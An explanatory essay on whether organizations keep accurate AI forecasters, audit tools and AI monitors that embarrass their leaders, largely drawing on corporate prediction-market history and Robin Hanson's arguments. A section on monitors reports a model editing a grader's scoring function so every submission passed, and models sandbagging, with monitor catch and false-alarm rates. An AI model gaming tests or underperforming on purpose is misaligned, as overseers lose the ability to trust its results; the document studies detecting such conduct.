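# Will organizations keep accurate AI forecasting and oversight tools that embarrass their leaders?

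## The tools, the leaders they judge, and four views of what will happen

Companies and governments now use AI systems to forecast events, to search records for fraud and error, and to watch other AI systems for misbehaviour. Some of the results will show that leaders were wrong, and those leaders usually decide whether the tools keep running, so an accurate tool may not last. Internal prediction markets, in which employees trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, are a precedent. Many large firms have tried them, and most dropped them after a short time even though the prices forecast well.

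Suppose a chief executive has told customers and investors that a new product will go on sale by 1 March. In December, someone on the planning staff asks an AI forecaster, a system that researches a question and returns a probability, how likely the company is to meet that date. The forecaster reviews the project's bug reports, test results and past schedules and puts the chance at 15%. The company still has time to warn customers, move engineers onto the project or cut features. But the chief executive would then have to tell the board why the company announced the date.

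The example is invented, but something similar happened at Siemens, the German engineering firm. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) cites an experiment there in which an internal market pointed to a missed software deadline while the firm's planning tools still suggested the team could meet it.

### What goes in and what comes out

An AI forecaster needs a question precise enough for someone to settle later, such as whether customers in the United States will be able to buy the product by 1 March. It splits the question into searches, reads the results and any internal documents it can access, and returns a probability with reasons. On public events, the best systems are now about as good as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports no statistically significant gap between a team of ten professional forecasters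 and a team of the ten best bots. Launch dates are somewhat different because much of the evidence is inside the firm.

A probability is also easy to dismiss, because a forecaster's accuracy has to be judged over many questions. If the product does go on sale by 1 March, the chief executive can claim to have proved the tool wrong, even though about 15 in 100 of the events that an accurate forecaster puts at 15% should happen.

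An AI audit tool is software that searches records, such as payments, contracts, bids or interview notes, for errors, fraud or broken rules. Each alert it issues identifies a transaction and the person or office responsible. The OECD's *AI System Uncovers Corruption in Public Bidding in Zhejiang, China* (2026) reports that one such system analysed public bidding data and issued risk alerts, and that investigators who followed them up confirmed cases of bribery and bid rigging involving officials.

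It matters whose records the tool reads. FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (2026) describes a system at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development for analysing every check that a grant recipient writes. That tool mostly exposes outsiders, and housing and technology experts worry that the department's leaders might use it for political ends, not that they might drop it. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, the independent inspector general uses a commercial chatbot to go through interview transcripts, documents and questionnaires from inspections of health facilities, and the managers under inspection do not control it (Graham, *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*, 2026). The hard case is a tool that exposes officials who can also obstruct it. Chen's *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero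 Trust’ being turned off* (2019) reported that a Chinese system which had helped catch 8,721 officials was meeting resistance from officials.

A monitor, often an AI model itself, checks the actions of AI agents for suspect behaviour. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, for instance by writing and running code. The monitor reads a transcript of the agent's actions, frequently with the agent's written reasoning, and produces a score or a flag that goes to further checks or to a person. The most serious behaviour it looks for is sabotage, in which an AI system covertly works against the people or organization it serves. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's monitoring as a series of layers, from automatic probes up to human responders, who are supposed to step in before an incident grows.

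Much of what monitors catch is cheating. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe how OpenAI's o3, given a contest problem to solve by writing a program, found that it shared a software library with the grader and edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass. Every AI reviewer they tried on the log flagged it. Across the whole test set, with the threshold set to flag 5% of transcripts that contained no misbehavior, the strongest reviewers caught nearly all cheating of this sort and around 80% of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Most of the sandbagging cases came from researchers who told a model to underperform and then deleted the instruction from the log, so the 80% figure might not hold for models that sandbag unprompted.

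Even a 5% false-alarm rate is a burden when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose one transcript in a thousand contains sandbagging. Out of 100,000 transcripts, a monitor with these error rates would flag 80 of the 100 that contain it and about 5,000 of the others, so only one alarm in 63 would be real. Someone would have to review every flagged transcript or build further checks to do so. The many false alarms also give a leader who has just assured a regulator that a model is safe an easy reason to dismiss the next one.

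### Unwelcome findings and what becomes of the tool

An unwelcome finding is an accurate result that contradicts a leader's stated position or exposes a leader's failure. A "leader" here is anyone who can keep the tool or shut it down, such as a chief executive, a minister or a department head. The result must be accurate to count, because shutting down a tool that produces mostly false alarms is good management. Outsiders can find it very hard to tell that apart from shutting down a tool that was right, because the leader will call the tool unreliable in both cases.

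The organization may close the tool, keep it without using it, or keep it and use it. An unused tool still produces reports, but they don't reach anyone who makes decisions. Leaders can use a forecast without following it. For example, a chief executive who reads the 15% forecast, asks what it is based on, and keeps the date for stated reasons has used it.

New tools usually have a champion, a senior person who pays for the tool and asks to see its results. A champion's enthusiasm can keep almost any tool running for a while, so a tool passes the test of survival only if it still runs, and its findings still reach decision-makers, after its first champion has gone. Google's early prediction market failed that test. Yagudin and colleagues note that it stopped after its main advocates left the company.

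### The leader's calculation

Why would anyone close a tool that helps the organization? One simple answer is that the leader receives a small part of the benefit and most of the embarrassment. A rough formula makes this easier to argue about. It is a device for sorting explanations, and nobody has measured its terms. A leader keeps a tool if

s×V − c − q×L + P > 0

with every term counted over a year.

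V is the tool's value to the organization. Yagudin and colleagues define the value of information as the difference between the value of the decisions an organization makes with it and without it, so even an accurate tool has a V of zero if it changes no decision. s is the share of V that the leader receives through pay, reputation or an easier job.

The leader's burden, c, covers money from their budget, staff time and the trouble of getting colleagues to cooperate. It can be large even when AI does the reading. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated a hack by a swarm of AI agents, it had about 1,300 transcripts to review, some of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. It spent roughly $400,000 on AI credits, according to Hall and Thompson.

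The chance of an unwelcome finding is q, and L is what the leader loses from one. The loss might be a bonus, a promotion or some authority over staff, and it can come before the project fails. In Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?*, the economist Robin Hanson points out that failed projects set off a search for scapegoats, so managers dislike any record showing that a respected source had doubts.

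P, the expected penalty for dropping the tool, is the chance that somebody notices multiplied by the harm the leader then suffers. A public promise can raise P. For example, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026, along with six reports of unexpected or worrying model behaviour. The framework is voluntary, but if the reports stopped, outsiders could ask why.

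Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool is worth $10m a year to a company and the leader's share is 5%, or $0.5m. The leader bears a cost of $0.1m and faces a 0.3 chance of an unwelcome finding that would cost them $2m, an expected loss of $0.6m. Nobody would penalize the leader for closing the tool. On balance, the leader expects to lose $0.2m by keeping the tool, so they close it, and the company loses $10m of value a year. The table shows this case and four variations, in millions of dollars.

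| Case | s×V | c | q×L | P | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.2 |
| The tool is free | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Original cost, with a penalty for dropping the tool | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| No penalty, but V and q both double | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Same penalty, but nobody reads the results | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.2 |

Even if the tool were free, the leader would still have reason to drop it, because the leader's expected loss alone exceeds their share of the tool's value. Improving the tool can strengthen that reason. A forecaster that finds twice as many real problems may be worth twice as much to the company, but it also doubles the leader's expected loss, and with these numbers the loss grows by more than the leader's share of the value.

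A rule that the tool must stay on may not fix the problem. In the last row, the leader does better by running the tool and ignoring it (+$0.2m) than by running it and reading it (+$0.1m). Cost and penalty are the same either way, so the comparison depends only on whether s×V is bigger than q×L. This assumes that an unread finding does the leader no harm. In practice, it might come out later in a lawsuit or an inquiry, and having ignored a warning can look worse than having received one.

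The formula may also explain why leaders adopt such tools. A chief executive who is sure of the launch date will think an unwelcome finding unlikely. With q at 0.05 instead of 0.3, the starting case comes out at +$0.3m, so the company buys the forecaster. When the 15% forecast arrives, the chief executive raises q, and the same calculation favours closing the forecaster.

The formula handles some cases badly. Some leaders care about the organization for its own sake, so their s is in effect much higher than their pay implies. L depends heavily on who sees the finding and when. A private warning in December may spare the chief executive a public failure in March, which would make the supposed loss a gain. Decisions in large organizations also tend to involve several people with different stakes, so whether the organization keeps the tool may depend on which of them controls the budget.

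### Four views

People who have thought about why organizations drop accurate tools, or whether AI will change this, mostly disagree about which factor has the largest effect.

Hanson thinks leaders reject accurate tools because the findings threaten them, which would make q×L the main factor. The firms he tried to sell prediction markets to usually accepted that the forecasts were cheap and more accurate, but were still not interested. This is suggestive, but it is a seller's account of why buyers said no, and buyers do not always give their reasons.

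The rival explanation is that the tools were not worth having, because s×V was small and c was large. Yagudin and colleagues take this explanation seriously. They suggest that a firm might not notice a method that made its decisions 20% better, and would then abandon it after the trial period. They also list social disruption among the likely causes, and say they are much surer that prediction markets failed to catch on than of why. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, an essay by a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, argues more bluntly that forecasting has not proved very useful even to the communities most enthusiastic about it.

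A more hopeful view is that AI makes these tools cheaper and easier to use, so organizations will keep ones they would once have dropped. The term that matters in this view is c. Alexander (2026) observes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, until recently, getting a forecast of the highest quality meant hiring a team for thousands of dollars and waiting weeks. AI forecasters remove most of that expense and delay. Alexander concedes, however, that politicians are hard to persuade to take forecasts seriously. Low prices may also make the tools less welcome, because a company that can afford to ask a thousand questions a year instead of ten will get more answers it dislikes as well as more useful ones.

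On the remaining view, a tool's survival depends on outside pressure. It lasts where someone the leader doesn't control would punish its closure, so P is the term to watch. Hanson partly shares this view. In the same essay, he places more hope for reform in making hypocrisy about forecasts visible enough to shame people out of it than in better methods.

These views can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations. If leaders close tools because they feel threatened, closures should come soon after unwelcome findings, and equally expensive tools that threaten no one should survive. If the tools were poor value, closures should follow tight budgets and low use, whatever the findings were. If cost was the obstacle, AI versions should last in the same organizations that gave up on the human-run ones. The effect of outside pressure can be tested by comparing similar organizations,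 only some of which face a law, an independent auditor or a public commitment. The most common event in the record is that a tool gradually falls out of use after its champion leaves, which fits the first two explanations equally well because the successor may have feared the findings or may never have seen the point of them.

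## How corporate prediction markets worked and how accurate they were

Corporate prediction markets improved forecast accuracy, but the gains were mostly modest, and only a few firms produced enough data to measure them. Accuracy matters here because bad forecasts would be enough to explain why firms dropped the markets, even if leaders hadn't felt threatened by them.

### From what an employee knows to a price

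In August 2004 a manager at Microsoft wanted to know when a team would finish a software-testing tool that was due in November. *Bet on It!* (Cherry, 2007) describes how the researcher Todd Proebsting set up a market with six contracts: one for delivery before November, one for each month from November to February, and one for anything later. Developers, program managers and the tool's future users each got $50 to bet with.

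Suppose each contract pays $1 if the tool ships in its period and nothing otherwise, and the November contract trades at 40 cents. A tester who has watched a key component fail all week puts the chance of a November launch at 10%. By that estimate the contract is worth 10 cents, so selling one at 40 cents brings an expected profit of 30 cents. The tester sells, and the price drops. A developer who knows that a fix is nearly ready might then buy, pushing the price partway back up. Once nobody thinks the price is wrong enough to justify a trade, the manager can read it as a probability, so 15 cents means about a 15% chance. When the tool ships, the sponsor pays whoever holds the contract for that period. If the launch missed November, the tester has made money and passed on the bad news without confronting the boss.

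Companies usually did not let staff risk their own money. At Google, everyone began each quarter with the same amount of a play currency called Goobles, and their holdings at the end became tickets for a raffle with $10,000 of prizes, according to Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*. The raffle made every extra Gooble worth the same. A single prize for the richest trader would have encouraged people to gamble on long shots, because everyone else would have won nothing.

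### Hanson's market maker

Stock exchanges use an order book, in which traders post offers to buy or sell and wait for others to accept them. This works badly in a market that 20 people check once a day, because the best offer to buy may be far below the best offer to sell, or there may be no offers at all.

Hanson's solution was an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and trades with anyone who accepts it. For a yes-or-no question, the program keeps track of a single quantity:

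C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Here y is the number of "yes" shares that traders hold, n is the number of "no" shares, ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. The sponsor chooses b, which controls how much the price moves with each trade. A trader pays the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The price of a yes share is e^(y/b) divided by (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)). The yes and no prices always lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they work as probabilities.

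Suppose b is 100 and amounts are in dollars. Before anyone trades, y and n are both zero, C is 100 × ln 2, or 69.3, and the price is 50 cents. A trader who buys 50 yes shares raises C to 97.4, so the purchase costs about $28. The shares cost 56 cents each on average because the price rises to about 62 cents during the purchase. The next 50 would cost about $34 and raise the price to 73 cents. The first trader collects $50 if the event happens, for a profit of about $22, and otherwise loses the $28.

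A trader who thinks the chance is 80% expects to profit on every share that costs less than 80 cents. They should therefore keep buying until the price reaches 80 cents, which takes about 139 shares and $92. Traders thus expect to make the most money by moving the price to their honest estimate of the chance. This holds only if they have enough money, do not mind risk and cannot affect the result.

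The sponsor covers the market maker's losses, which can't exceed a fixed limit. If traders buy 500 yes shares for about $431 and the answer is yes, the sponsor owes them $500 and loses about $69. Further buying would bring the loss closer to the limit of 100 × ln 2, or about $69.31, but never above it. With six contracts that start at equal prices, such as one for each of six possible launch periods, the limit is 100 × ln 6, or about $179.

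If b is too low, one small bet swings the price, and if it is too high, even informed bets hardly move it. Henry Berg and Proebsting, who both ran markets at Microsoft, suggest a rule of thumb in *Corporate Applications of Prediction Markets* (The Journal of Prediction Markets, 2009). The sponsor decides how large a bet should move the price to 99%, then calculates b from that amount. If a $1,000 bet should move the price from 50% to 99%, b is about 256 and the sponsor can lose at most about $177.

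*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) lists the systems that companies used. Google, Hewlett-Packard, Nokia and Siemens ran order books. Many organizations used market makers based on Hanson's design, including Ford, Koch Industries, Microsoft, General Electric, Chevron, Lockheed Martin and NASA. A smaller group, including Boeing and Genentech, used other kinds of market maker.

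### The early trials

The oldest corporate prediction market in the research literature was at Siemens, where it correctly predicted that a software project would miss its deadline. Gerhard Ortner reported on it in 1998. One correct prediction is weak evidence of how often such a market would be right.

Chen and Plott ran 12 prediction markets at Hewlett-Packard between 1996 and 1999 and reported the results in *Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (2002). Eleven of the markets were on monthly sales of products such as printers, usually three months ahead. Chen and Plott divided the range of possible sales into eight to ten intervals and created a contract for each that paid $1 if sales fell within it. Between 7 and 26 people traded in each market. Most came from marketing and finance, but Chen and Plott also recruited about five people from the company's research labs, who knew little about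 the products, so that the others would have someone to trade with. Each market ran for a week and opened only at lunchtime and from late afternoon until the next morning, because managers did not want trading to distract people from their work.

The company had an official forecast in eight of the 12 cases, and the market came closer in six of them. That often-quoted figure makes the market look better than it was. In three of the six, the two forecasts were very close, and for one product both were more than 50% too high. By Chen and Plott's figures, the official forecasts missed by an average of 22% across the eight cases and the markets by 20%. The markets were better at showing whether the official forecast was too high or too low. In all eight cases, prices put a higher probability on the side of the official forecast where sales ended up.

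Managers also used the official forecast to set quotas and pay, so it may not have been anyone's honest best guess. Chen and Plott heard that people preparing the official forecasts had used market activity more than once, which would have improved those forecasts and reduced the market's advantage.

Microsoft's results sound stronger. In the presentation *Prediction Markets at Microsoft*, Berg (2007) listed 12 markets on project schedules and called them "extremely accurate, sometimes uncannily so". The contract with the highest price was usually right, and when it wasn't, the right one was usually next to it. Counting neighbouring contracts is generous, because in a market with six contracts, like the one on the testing tool, the favourite and its neighbours can cover half of the possibilities. Berg also acknowledged that Microsoft had too little data to score the markets properly and often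 had no other forecast to compare them with. On subjects other than schedules, accuracy depended on how much the traders knew and how many took part.

Intel tried a related design, closer to a racetrack betting pool than to a stock market. *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation* reports that the design beat the company's official sales forecast 59% of the time. It was most accurate for short-term forecasts.

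### Google, Ford and a third firm

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) draws on far more trades, from markets that three companies had set up for their own purposes. At Google, any employee could trade, mostly on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals. Cowgill helped create that market while he worked there. Ford invited people in marketing, engineering and design to forecast weekly sales of six vehicle models and to guess which new features would appeal to focus groups. At the third firm, a small hand-picked group forecast outside events such as commodity prices, unemployment and elections. The published paper leaves this firm anonymous, but the 2013 draft identifies it as Koch Industries.

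The study measures accuracy by mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes. If an expert's forecasts of truck sales are off by 1,000 one week and 200 the next, the mean squared error is 520,000, the average of 1,000,000 and 40,000. A market that is off by 600 in both weeks has a mean squared error of 360,000. Both missed by 600 on average, but the market's error score is 31% lower because squaring gives more weight to the expert's one large miss. That weighting makes some sense for a carmaker, since a very large miss can leave a plant without parts.

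| | Google | Ford | Koch Industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2005 – September 2007 | May – December 2010 | March 2008 – January 2013 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
| Rival forecast | Derived from ranges an expert drew up | Official weekly sales forecast | Derived from ranges or midpoints an expert chose |
| Market's mean squared error, as a share of the rival's | 73% | 74% | 92% and 91% |
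| Probability of so large a gap by chance | Below 0.001 | 0.104 | 0.002 |

Cowgill and Zitzewitz sum this up as an improvement of up to 25%. A 25% cut in mean squared error shrinks the typical miss by about 13%, so an expert who is usually off by 1,000 vehicles would be off by about 870. That could be worth a lot to a company that orders millions of parts, but a manager would struggle to notice it from week to week.

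Ford's is the toughest comparison, because the company used its official forecast to plan production and had long employed people to make such forecasts. It is also the least certain, because it covers only 13 weeks. A gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if the two methods were equally good. At Google, nobody had made a formal forecast. The organizers had asked the relevant product manager to divide the possible outcomes into equally likely ranges, and the researchers took the middle of those ranges as the manager's prediction. A manager might put less effort into that than into a forecast used to plan production.

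The Ford figures also suggest that the company should have used the market alongside the expert's forecast, not instead of it. When Cowgill and Zitzewitz combined the two forecasts statistically, the market got a weight of 0.67 and the expert 0.38, which means the expert had useful information that the market price didn't reflect. Most traders had no access to the official forecast.

Prices at Google and Koch were also fairly well calibrated, meaning that contracts that traded at around 30 cents paid out roughly 30% of the time.

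### Where the prices went wrong

Google's traders were too optimistic about the company. In the earlier study, Cowgill and colleagues found that contracts on outcomes good for Google traded about 10 percentage points too high. The gap was wider on questions with two possible outcomes, where the contract on the good outcome traded at 46 cents on average but returned only about 20 cents.

This optimism was confined to things employees could influence, such as whether a project would finish on time or an office would open. Forecasts of demand for Google's products did not show it, and Koch's forecasts of outside events generally didn't either. So the prices were least reliable on the questions most likely to embarrass a manager, and they erred in the manager's favour. A launch priced at 46% would already have been awkward for the person who promised it, and its real chance of happening was probably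 lower.

Mood seems to explain part of the bias. The bias was about 4 points larger on the day after a 2% rise in Google's share price, and the effect then disappeared. If good news about the company had caused both the price rise and the change in forecasts, the change in forecasts should have lasted. New hires were also more optimistic than longer-serving employees. Most had come straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suspect they had not yet learned to tell a goal from a forecast. Google advised teams to set goals they would meet about 65% of the time.

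People who worked on a project, and their friends, tended to bet on its success. They may have been overconfident or wanted senior managers to see a high price. Better-informed colleagues could profit by betting against them. Experienced and previously successful traders did so, weaker traders dropped out, and the bias disappeared after about two years. A firm that ran a trial for only one or two quarters would have seen its market when it was most biased.

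Ford's markets on new features never had time to improve. They opened each feature at 50 cents, and most of those that traded below 70 cents were badly overpriced. Features that got a mixed reception from employees never reached the required level of interest in the focus groups. But the data cover only the first 15 days, after which Ford changed the rules so that payouts depended on the final market price instead of the focus groups' opinions.

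Prediction markets in small groups suffer from thin trading, meaning too few people making too few trades. *Forecasting Uncertain Events with Small Groups* (Chen, Fine and Huberman, 2001) tested how serious this problem is with groups of 8 to 13 students at Hewlett-Packard's labs. Each student saw a few random draws from an urn that held three balls for the correct answer and one for each of nine wrong answers. The study scored each forecasting method by how far its probabilities were from those that someone who had seen all the draws would calculate, so a perfect score was zero. Averaged over five sessions, a forecast made with no information scored 1.69 and the market's final prices scored 1.18. The students then stated their own probabilities about new draws. Multiplying those probabilities together and rescaling them scored 0.51, and a formula that also accounted for how each student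 had behaved in the market scored 0.40.

The second approach is a prediction poll, in which people state probabilities directly and an algorithm combines them. The experiment is a little unfair to the kind of markets companies came to run, because it had short trading rounds and no market maker. Hanson's market-maker program lets people trade at any time, but if hardly anyone does, the price stays close to the number the sponsor started with.

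These results raise doubts about whether trading itself helped in the corporate trials. Because the trials compared a crowd of traders with one expert or one official forecast, they cannot separate the effect of trading from the effect of asking more people. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* describes experiments in which markets did about as well overall as ordinary meetings and the Delphi method, in which participants revise anonymous estimates over several rounds.

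Traders might also change the outcome they are betting on. Koleman Strumpf, who edited the special issue of The Journal of Prediction Markets, notes that an employee can make a project fail much more easily than make it succeed. Berg reported the same concern about Microsoft's schedule markets, where one person could conceivably delay a project enough for a contract on a later completion date to pay out.

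*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models a market in which two people trade in turn and then each decide half of the outcome. If the first trader thinks the second is likely to trade as well, the first does best to move the price to a preset level, which is 80% or 20% under Hanson's logarithmic rule. Both can then profit by making the outcome fit their bets, and the price reveals very little about what either of them knew. The price becomes informative again only when the second person is unlikely enough to trade. This is a worst case because two people control the result completely, while most launches depend on many more. Google's prizes also came to only $25 to $100 a quarter for each active trader, which is not much of a reason to hold up a product. Larger prizes would attract more careful forecasts but also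 make this kind of interference more tempting.

### Whether anyone decided differently

None of these studies measured whether a better forecast changed a decision, though they include a few anecdotes. They therefore don't establish the tool's value to the organization, which is V in the leader's calculation.

The best example comes from Google. For six quarters the company had failed to hire a senior executive for a new project, and traders had consistently bet against it. Cowgill and Zitzewitz quote an executive joking at a company-wide meeting about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing" before announcing changes to the plans and to the kind of candidate the company wanted. Google filled the job that quarter. The prices may have added some embarrassment, but after six failed quarters the executives would have known something was wrong without them.

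Ford said in a 2011 press release that it had decided against a bicycle carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner because of trading in its features market. That is a more direct claim, although it rests on the least accurate market in the study. The decisions could still have been sound, because the features market priced unpopular ideas too high, and an idea that did badly even there was probably a poor one.

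Some of the most important questions never had a market. Google ran markets on over 60% of its quarterly goals. It left out projects that were too secret for a market open to all staff, and avoided the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as revenue from advertising auctions.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to test whether prediction markets affected how Google's goals turned out by randomly choosing which goals would get a market. They dropped the plan after calculating that Google had too few suitable goals for the experiment to detect anything but an implausibly large effect. Google's market was one of the largest any company had run, so most other companies would have had even less chance of detecting an effect.

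## The case that leaders reject accurate forecasts that threaten them

Robin Hanson thinks companies dropped accurate prediction markets mainly because the forecasts threatened the people in charge. Part of his argument applies even to a manager who cares only about the company, and none of it requires managers to be lazy or dishonest. GiveWell's *A conversation with Robin Hanson on January 15, 2014* (2014) lists him as chief scientist of Consensus Point, a prediction-market vendor, so he has an interest in the question.

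### Why a manager might want success but not the forecast

In his 2011 Cato Unbound essay, Hanson argues that leaders attract followers partly by being personally impressive. Employees and investors rarely see enough of a leader's decisions to judge them one by one, so they rely on general impressions. A public record of forecasts lets them check those impressions. A chief executive whose record shows four missed launch dates out of five looks worse than a rival who missed as many but has no public record.

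Large projects also need support from several departments. Finance has to pay for a new product, engineering has to staff it and sales has to plan around it. Once they have all agreed, a forecast of a delay gives each of them a reason to back out. Hanson says the people who built such a coalition are therefore reluctant to let a late change in the forecast endanger it. They often value visible support more than accurate feedback.

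An accurate forecast of failure also takes away a manager's excuse that the project failed through bad luck and nobody could have known. In *Fail Faster*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that the manager's bosses tend to accept this excuse because they were in charge too and don't want the blame either. A market price of 15% in December would undermine the excuse for all of them. An analyst who takes the warning to the manager's bosses may therefore find them no more willing to hear it.

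A reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out that a forecast can also give a manager an excuse, since the manager could say everybody knew at the start that there was a 40% chance of failure. That works if the bosses approved the project knowing the risk, but it doesn't help someone who has already promised customers a date. If Hanson is right, leaders should mind a forecast much less before they commit than afterwards.

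Those motives are mostly self-protective, but Hanson also describes a motive to keep a team working hard. He thinks managers can get more effort out of a team by making it believe that a deadline is achievable but not certain. To use invented numbers, suppose a team works weekends because it thinks it has an even chance of finishing by 1 March, when its true chance, even with the weekend work, is 15%. If the manager shows the team the 15% forecast, people may stop working weekends, and the chance might fall to 5%. A manager who cared only about meeting the date would therefore hide the forecast. Hanson adds that organizations often prefer overconfident managers, because such managers push harder when a team falls behind and so deliver more overall. His essay contains no data for either claim.

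A manager who closes a prediction market to protect an excuse benefits at the company's expense. If the forecast would have demoralized the team, closing the market might be good for the company too, although showing the price only to senior managers could prevent most of that harm.

### Eight theories of disinterest

In *Discussion of Microsoft PredictionPoint*, slides responding to Henry Berg's account of Microsoft's prediction markets, Hanson (2007) found it striking that scheduling was a "big win, yet low interest". "Big win" is generous, given how little data Berg had. Hanson linked the low interest to managers' habit of promising software too early, which their bosses like because an early date makes a manager look capable. He cited a 2004 study by Jørgensen and colleagues in support. Accurate schedule forecasts would expose the habit that won some of these managers their bosses' approval.

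The slides list eight possible reasons for disinterest in prediction markets. The table puts them in plainer words and sorts them by type.

| Hanson's theory | Kind of reason |
|---|---|
| 1. The extra accuracy is not worth the time it takes | Cost |
| 2. Organizations avoid new methods unless being new is part of their image | Habit |
| 3. Adopting a market would suggest that the organization is doing badly and needs help | Threat |
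| 4. Markets threaten the people who already make the forecasts | Threat |
| 5. Companies fear breaking insider-trading laws | Law |
| 6. Companies do not want information to leak to outsiders | Cost, mainly |
| 7. Managers want room to fudge so that they look good to their superiors | Threat |
| 8. Managers want room to fudge for the benefit of their staff and outsiders | Threat |

Half of the theories on the list involve a threat, but to different people. In the fourth, the threat is to the staff who produce the official forecast, and a chief executive might be happy to see them outperformed. The sixth is hard to classify. A company is harmed if a competitor learns that its product is late, but "outsiders" may also include investors who have heard a more optimistic account from the chief executive.

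The third theory could matter less if more companies used prediction markets. In *Fail Faster*, Hanson compares these markets to cost accounting. If no company kept cost accounts, a manager who proposed them would seem to be accusing colleagues of theft. Now that every company keeps them, a manager who wanted to abolish them would look like a thief. Similarly, proposing a market on a project today implies that people are not telling the truth about it through the usual channels. If most projects had a market, refusing one would look suspicious.

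The legal theory has some substance. Staff who can see that an important launch will probably be late know something that could move the share price, and they may be breaking the law if they trade shares on it. In *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets*, Hanson (2007) considered how to change the rules to leave more room for such markets. But he told GiveWell that the legal obstacles could be overcome and that most internal markets would already be legal. A company can reduce the gambling problem by supplying all the money itself. The law might explain why a company keeps its most sensitive questions off a market, but not why it closes one that has run for years without trouble.

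Managers mostly give other reasons for rejecting prediction markets. According to Overcoming Bias' *The Trouble With Track Records*, they complain that the markets are too complex, disrupt the local culture and leak information. These complaints are weak evidence against Hanson's explanation, because a manager who felt threatened would be unlikely to admit it. They don't support his explanation either, and since it treats every stated reason as a pretext, it needs evidence other than what managers say.

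In the 2014 conversation, Hanson said it was unclear why most organizations were reluctant, and suggested resistance from those in power as a possible reason. He was more definite in an interview with American Banker, which reported that the biggest barrier, ahead of legal problems, was that the truth in the forecasts was unwelcome.

### What executives are reported to have said

The most quotable evidence is four remarks that Hanson published in Overcoming Bias' *Prediction Market Quotes*. An official in a G7 government, who also advised its head of state, said a prediction market experiment had succeeded but would not continue because it "interferes with our ability to shape the narrative" on policy. The chief executive of a leading bank praised a market for spotting risks but turned it down, saying that only the chief executive and the chief executive's subordinates could tell the board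 about "unexploded bombs". A partner at a consulting firm thought that objective truth should never be more than an optional input. A management expert at an Ivy League university compared prediction markets to a precocious child who keeps mentioning things that others have agreed not to discuss.

Hanson heard these remarks secondhand from one unnamed person, whom he describes as senior and trustworthy, who had spent several years promoting prediction markets. The speakers are also unnamed, and nothing indicates whether the promoter wrote their words down at the time. One Overcoming Bias reader noticed that the banker supposedly called the product a "crowdsourced real-time risk radar", which sounds like the salesperson's phrase. Another asked whether the promoter had tried hedge funds and trading firms, where people have more reason to care about being right.

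Only the official and the banker were turning down a market. The other two were giving opinions about markets in general. The official's remark is more useful than the banker's because the official conceded that the experiment worked, so poor accuracy wasn't the reason for the refusal. The banker seems to have objected more to who would see the forecast than to the forecast itself. A reader suggested showing the results only to the chief executive, and if that would have satisfied the banker, the problem was smaller than Hanson's argument implies. The remarks show that his explanation is believable to someone who sold these systems. They can't show how common such motives are, because a promoter remembers and repeats striking refusals rather than ordinary ones like "we had no time for it".

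*How employees who bet can guide a company's future* (Taylor, 2010) describes two similar trials by another vendor, Crowdcast, a start-up that ran markets for companies. In one, hundreds of employees at a large video game company forecast the review scores of games in development, and their forecasts were 32% more accurate than the marketing department's. Accuracy fell with seniority. The executives were delighted with the forecasts, even though these were about the company's own products, but the company wanted to remain anonymous. Crowdcast's chief executive suggested that the story might "undermine the credibility of their awesome management".

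The second trial was at a consumer goods company, where the market forecast sales, new customers and the price of oil. It beat the official forecast on every measure, but Crowdcast still lost the contract. Crowdcast blamed the head of sales, a 20-year veteran who ignored the results. Hanson's fourth theory might explain this, but a veteran could also reasonably find one short trial unconvincing. Together, the two cases suggest that executives may welcome an accurate forecast but dislike a ranking of who forecasts well.

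### Where resistance should be strongest

Hanson's view can be tested without relying on what managers say. If he is right, leaders should be most resistant to forecasts about their own projects and least resistant to forecasts about outside events such as oil prices or elections. A chief executive surprised by a recession can share the blame with every other chief executive, but the blame for a missed launch date falls on whoever announced it. Resistance should also grow with the number of people who can see the forecast.

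The main rival explanation, that the markets weren't worth the effort, implies roughly the opposite. Companies can often get free forecasts of outside events from existing markets, but only their own staff know whether a software component keeps failing. If usefulness decided which markets survived, those on internal projects should do relatively well, although Yagudin and colleagues point out that a schedule forecast may not change what anyone does about a late project. Still, evidence that companies kept markets on outside events and dropped equally cheap ones on their own deadlines would favour Hanson's explanation.

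The 2007 slides proposed a test like this. Researchers would identify where the theories differ, record the relevant facts about many cases, and see which theory fits best. That would be better evidence than anecdotes if the cases included markets that lasted.

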